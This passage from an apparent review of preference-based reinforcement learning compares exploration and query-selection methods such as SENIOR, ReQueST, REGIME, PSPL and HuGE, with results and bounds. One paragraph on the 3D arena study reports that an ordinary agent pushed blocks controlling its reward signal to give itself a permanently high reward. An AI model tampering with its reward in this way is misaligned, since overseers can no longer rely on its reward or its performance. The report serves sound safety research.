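From these it picks pairs of clips that move in different directions. It finds each clip's main axis by principal component analysis, which gives the line along which the points vary most, and prefers pairs whose axes have a low cosine similarity. This analysis ignores the order of the points, so pulling a door open and pushing it shut along the same path give the same axis. The rule may therefore treat the two clips as similar, although a person could rank them immediately.

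Rewarding motion also has the drawback of scoring an arm that waves about well and an arm that holds a door open after finishing the task badly. For a task such as standing still, the rater would tend not to see the best clips.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

SENIOR combined with MRN averaged a 97% success rate on the six Meta-World tasks described earlier after a million steps, compared with 70% for RUNE with MRN and 53% for QPA. It had reached 88% by half a million steps. On Door Lock, it came close to 100% with 250 queries, while the other methods needed at least 1,000.

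In an ablation, SENIOR's selection rule and exploration bonus each improved on MRN alone. The selection rule contributed most on Door Lock and the exploration bonus did well on Handle Press, so exploration doesn't account for all of the gains. Ni and colleagues also chose the best of three decay rates for β, which favours SENIOR over methods without such a choice.

A scripted rater that made no mistakes answered all the queries in the main comparison. When 10% of the answers on two tasks were deliberately wrong, success rates fell sharply for both SENIOR's selection rule and QPA.

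Ni and colleagues then ran trained policies on a real UR5 robot arm. They rebuilt four tasks in simulation to match the real set-up, retrained every method there and transferred each method's best policy without further training. Each policy had 20 attempts per task:

| Task | SENIOR with MRN | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Door Open | 85% | 55% |
| Door Close | 100% | 100% |
| Box Open | 90% | 55% |
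| Box Close | 60% | 35% |

These results show how well finished policies handle a real arm and noisy measurements. No training took place on the real arm, and nobody compared clips of it. Each figure comes from one selected policy, so 20 attempts are also little evidence of how another training run would have turned out.

### Does approval keep the agent close to home?

The bonus does favour positions close to those already preferred. If the arm reaches a position five bandwidths from every preferred one, the ratio there can't exceed about 0.004, even if the arm has been there only once. This assumes 1,000 states in the sample of visits and the same bandwidth for both densities. PEBBLE's entropy reward would be high there.

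Maps of the arm's movements on Door Lock fit this. Within 200,000 steps, the SENIOR agent concentrated on the area around the lock, while RUNE's agent did not clearly do so. Ni and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it probably is one on these tasks. The hand has to reach a lock, handle or window, so the preferred clips soon show where it should go.

A preferred clip is only the better of two, though. If both clips in an early query show the arm in the wrong corner, the preferred one still adds to the density there. The agent may then return to that corner and produce more clips of it for the rater. PB² trains several agents to guard against this, but SENIOR trains only one.

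Other parts of the method also lead the agent to unfamiliar states. Training starts with 9,000 steps of entropy pretraining, SAC adds random actions, and the learned reward can be high in states no rater has seen. The bonus also fades. If β shrinks at every environment step, even the slowest of the three decay rates brings it below 0.00001 by 100,000 steps. The concentration around the lock at 200,000 steps would then be due more to the learned reward and earlier experience than to the bonus at that moment.

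So SENIOR keeps the agent near approved behaviour, mostly early on. Trying it on a task where the first approved movements lead away from the best solution would show how much this matters, but the published tests don't include one.

### Judging behaviour that never happened

All the methods so far show raters something the agent has done. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, removed this limit. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of the environment from recorded movements. It then invents trajectories inside the model and asks the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The user can thus condemn driving off a road before any car has done so. (Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons could replace the labels.)

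ReQueST uses four objectives and generates a separate trajectory for each. The last column describes the clips they produced in a car racing game:

| Objective | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High predicted reward | Find behaviour that the reward model wrongly likes | The car follows the road and turns |
| Low predicted reward | Collect examples of dangerous behaviour | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
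| Uncertainty | Settle disagreements within the ensemble | The car slows down at the edge of the road |
| Novelty | Cover behaviour unlike the labelled examples | The car stands still |

The first objective can reveal a shared overestimate before the agent acts on it. The second shows people dangers that a reward-seeking agent would avoid. Seeking novelty produced clips of a parked car because most of the labelled clips showed a moving car.

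To keep the inventions plausible, the program adds a second term to each objective J:

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the learned model. Suppose one invented clip has an objective of 5 but a log-probability of only −20, because the robot's leg passes through the floor. A more ordinary clip has an objective of 3 and a log-probability of −4. With λ = 0, the program chooses the impossible clip. With λ = 0.2, the scores are 1 and 2.2, and it chooses the ordinary one.

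### How much depends on the model

Reddy and colleagues' clearest result comes from a task in which an agent moves a point around a square. The agent started in one corner during training and in the opposite corner, near a trap, during the final test. With methods that queried real trajectories, agents almost never reached the trap in training, and they failed in 75% of the tests as a result. ReQueST learned to label every unsafe position correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

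That test made synthesis easy because the researchers wrote the model of the environment by hand and set λ to 0, so the program could place the point anywhere. When they tested the reward models from the training corner, synthesis did no better than real trajectories and sometimes did worse. They found the same when classifying handwritten digits.

The car racing game required a learned model. Even with a large λ, the first invented clips were incomprehensible, so the team had to start every clip from a real image. The best setting let the model predict each next state and allowed no impossible jumps. ReQueST still beat the methods that used clips of real driving, which varied little and rarely showed the car off the road. Each comparison used three runs, and simulated users gave all the labels.

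Synthesis still requires exploration, but at an earlier stage, when collecting data to train the model. Reddy and colleagues mostly trained their models on random movements, which might be dangerous. A model trained only on clips of the Quadruped twitching would also have no sound basis for generating a clip of it walking, so the rater might approve a gait that the real robot can't perform.

### Human explorers and human judges

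In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022), people did the exploring. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours steering an agent around a simulated three-dimensional arena. The task was to eat three apples without falling off the edge, but the contractors were told to explore so that the model would cover the whole arena.

The learned model then produced videos, and contractors drew a curve under each one to show how good every moment was. They drew 500 of these reward sketches for videos of random movements and 200 for videos that the program had optimised for high or low predicted reward. One contractor drew the sketches in each round, and all 700 took only 10 hours of work.

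The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent ate all three but fell more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST reduced unsafe events in training by a factor of 3 to 20, and the remaining ones were all slips by the contractors. In a second arena, the agent had to avoid blocks that controlled its reward signal. The ordinary agent pushed them to give itself a permanently high reward, while ReQueST's agent could still do the task.

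Invented clips can also lack variety. Only about 10 of the 500 random videos showed the agent eating an apple. When the team replaced the sketches with labels for good, unsafe and neutral moments, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Sketches worked better because a contractor could also reward the agent for getting closer to an apple. The team wrote a separate bonus for eating one, so the human feedback didn't define the whole task.

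Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can recognise danger and, to some extent, that danger gives some warning. But danger can come without warning, as when a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor opens its hand. Their experiment is good evidence that people can judge synthetic clips, although the participants drew curves rather than comparing pairs.

### Exploring before anyone answers

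Theorists have studied how much exploration is enough to guarantee a good policy. REGIME, the algorithm in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), explores before it has any human feedback, as PEBBLE does. It collects trajectories that cover the features the reward could depend on. People then make all the comparisons, and REGIME fits a reward to them. People can work in parallel, and the same trajectories can be used for several tasks.

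REGIME spreads its data over reward features, such as speed and height, while PEBBLE measures distance between raw states. Using reward features avoids rewarding twitches that no rater cares about, but somebody has to know the right features in advance.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues give the amount of data REGIME needs to come within ε of the best policy, in an environment with a finite number of states and actions, as

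$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{|S|^2 |A|\, d + \kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, d is the number of features, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Halving ε requires about four times as much data. The constant κ reflects how predictable answers can become. For a choice that is a coin toss it would be 4, and for one where the totals differ by 5 it would be about 150, because near-certain answers reveal little.

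However, REGIME relies on finding the policy that covers the features best, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that no computationally efficient method is known to do this reliably, even for small finite environments.

### Random rewards and planned comparisons

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues replace that search with randomness. Their algorithm draws a reward at random, with more variation in directions the comparisons haven't settled, and trains a policy to maximise it. One version centres the draws on the current estimate. A pure-exploration version centres them on zero, so the agent doesn't favour behaviour that already looks good. After T rounds, the pure-exploration version returns a policy whose shortfall is, with high probability, at most

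$$\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\kappa d^3}{T}}\right)$$

Quadrupling the number of rounds halves this limit. The proof assumes a reliable solver, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model.

To choose comparisons from a batch, the refined algorithm uses the difference x between the two trajectories' features. It picks the comparisons that most increase the determinant of

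$$V = \lambda I + \sum_x x x^{\top}$$

The determinant grows most when the comparisons cover different directions. For the hopping robot, with λ set to 1 for simplicity, two comparisons whose movements each differ by (1, 1) in speed and height give a determinant of 5. Replacing one of them with a comparison that differs by (1, −1), which would separate speed from height, raises the determinant to 9. The program can choose this comparison only if the random exploration has produced a fast, low movement.

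V also doesn't reflect how predictable the rater's choice is. If speed has a weight of 2, a pair that differs by 10 units of speed adds far more to the determinant than a pair that differs by 1, but the rater's choice on the first pair is already certain and so provides almost no information. The guarantees include κ to account for this.

The team tested the algorithms on balancing a pole on a cart, using ten runs and preferences computed from the true reward. All versions performed nearly as well as an agent trained on that reward. The version with planned comparisons scored highest and needed far fewer queries. Such savings depend on the task, because theory rules them out in the worst case.

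### Comparing two plausible policies

Posterior sampling accounts for uncertainty by choosing complete policies based on samples from a posterior, a probability distribution over the possibilities that remain plausible given the data. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) applied this method to both the reward and the environment, and claimed the first regret guarantee for preference-based learning.

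Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, adapted it to finding the best final policy. In each episode, their algorithm, PSPL, does the following:

1. It draws two plausible rewards and two plausible models of the environment from the posterior.
2. It computes the best policy for each combination and runs both.
3. It asks the rater which trajectory is better and updates the posterior.

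If one plausible reward favours crawling and the other trotting, the rater compares a crawl with a trot, and the answer directly informs which policy to adopt. As the candidate rewards converge, however, the two trajectories will look more alike and the rater may have to guess.

PSPL can begin with a set of old comparisons. It describes the rater who made them by two numbers, one for how consistently they act on their own view and one for how close that view is to the true reward. After K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the policy's shortfall is with high probability at most

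$$\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{S^2 A H^3}{K}}\right)$$

Good comparisons collected earlier from a competent rater lower this limit. The proof requires finite sets of states and actions, and it requires people to judge whole trajectories. It is of little use for a body like the Quadruped's, because sorting each of its 56 measurements into just two categories gives about 7 × 10¹⁶ states, and the limit grows in proportion to the number of states.

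Computing exact posteriors is also impractical, so the working version refits its models on randomly altered data. For example, each new answer has a 75% chance of being included in a given refit.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested PSPL on RiverSwim and MountainCar, two small standard problems, where it had lower regret than Novoseller and colleagues' algorithm. They also applied it to image generation with Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of more than 500,000 human choices between images, and they report higher final rewards than with Novoseller and colleagues' algorithm. The human choices had already been collected, so the experiment doesn't test whether people find PSPL's own comparisons easy to answer.

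### Setting the balance by hand

RUNE's weight β acts on the agent's reward. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, put an explicit weight into the choice of the query itself. Their program estimates how uncertain the reward model's last layer is, picks a promising candidate from the policy's outputs and looks for a rival to compare it with. Each possible rival gets the score

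$$J_\alpha = \alpha\, z_{\text{strong}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{uncertain}}$$

The first term is high for rivals that are likely to be good, and the second is high for rivals where the outcome is hard to predict. The program standardises both so that neither dominates just because of its scale. Suppose rival A scores 1.5 for strength and −0.5 for uncertainty, and rival B scores −0.5 and 1. With α = 0.5, A has the higher combined score, 0.5 to B's 0.25. With α = 0.25, B has the higher combined score, 0.625 to A's 0.

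On a two-dimensional optimisation problem, α = 0.5 needed the fewest queries across 38 runs. Cercola and colleagues then trained reward models for a small language model with 70 million parameters. Another reward model stood in for the human rater:

| Comparisons | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (three runs) | 59.6% | 59.7% | 59.3% | 56.1% |
| 3,500 (one run) | 58.7% | 61.6% | 63.5% | 54.9% |

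The figures are the share of unseen comparisons that the reward model predicted correctly. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration matters less once the model has more data, which would explain why the best α rose to 1. With 1,400 comparisons, though, α hardly mattered. The change in the best α was also seen in only a single run with 1,000 test prompts, so each figure is uncertain by about 1.5 points from chance alone. The evidence for an advantage over random pairs is clearer than the evidence for any particular α.

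The rule can choose only among outputs the policy generates, however much weight it gives to uncertainty. The study measured the reward model's accuracy, so it does not show whether the policies improved.

### Letting people steer

In HuGE, the method in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023), people's answers influence where the agent explores but don't become the reward it trains on. The agent has a goal, such as a fully open drawer. People compare states it has reached, and the program fits a goal selector to their answers. The selector then picks a promising state from past experience, called a breadcrumb. The agent returns to that state and acts at random for a while, which may bring it closer to the goal.

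The policy learns separately, from relabelled experience. If the goal was the handle but the arm ended at the edge of the table, the program treats the attempt as a correct example of reaching the edge. The agent therefore learns to reach many places, including some that were never its goal.

This separation limits the damage from bad answers. Suppose a person wrongly prefers the edge of the table to the handle. A PEBBLE agent may learn a reward for staying at the edge. HuGE's agent wastes time exploring there, but what it learns about getting there is still correct. If people keep making this mistake, though, the agent may never find the handle. The HuGE team also tested the method with human feedback.

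Liang and colleagues contrast RUNE with earlier methods in which people guided exploration by supplying additional trajectories, which RUNE does not require. In HuGE, people's comparisons guide exploration, but a goal state can't express everything a rater may care about. For example, two robots can reach the same spot, one by walking and the other by dragging itself along the floor, and a backflip ends in much the same position as it began.

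### Six ways to steer exploration

The last column covers the main tests of the methods named in the first.

| What steers the agent | What it seeks | What it tends to leave unseen | Tested with people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (PEBBLE) | States far from those already visited | Skilled movements that differ little in raw state | Yes, with the researchers as raters, but not with and without pretraining |
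| Disagreement (RUNE) | Movements the reward models score differently | Movements all the models wrongly score low | No, scripted raters |
| Approval (SENIOR) | Rarely visited places that are common in preferred clips | Good behaviour far from anything preferred so far | No, a scripted rater; trained policies ran on a real arm |
| Synthesis (ReQueST) | Invented clips with high or low reward, uncertainty or novelty | Events the learned model can't produce | Yes, with contractors who drew reward curves |
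| Design (REGIME, randomised exploration, PSPL) | Comparisons that narrow down the reward or the best policy | Differences missing from the chosen features | Not with live raters; PSPL used a dataset of human choices |
| Human steering (HuGE) | States people judge to be closer to the goal | Routes people overlook, and how the agent moves on the way | Yes |
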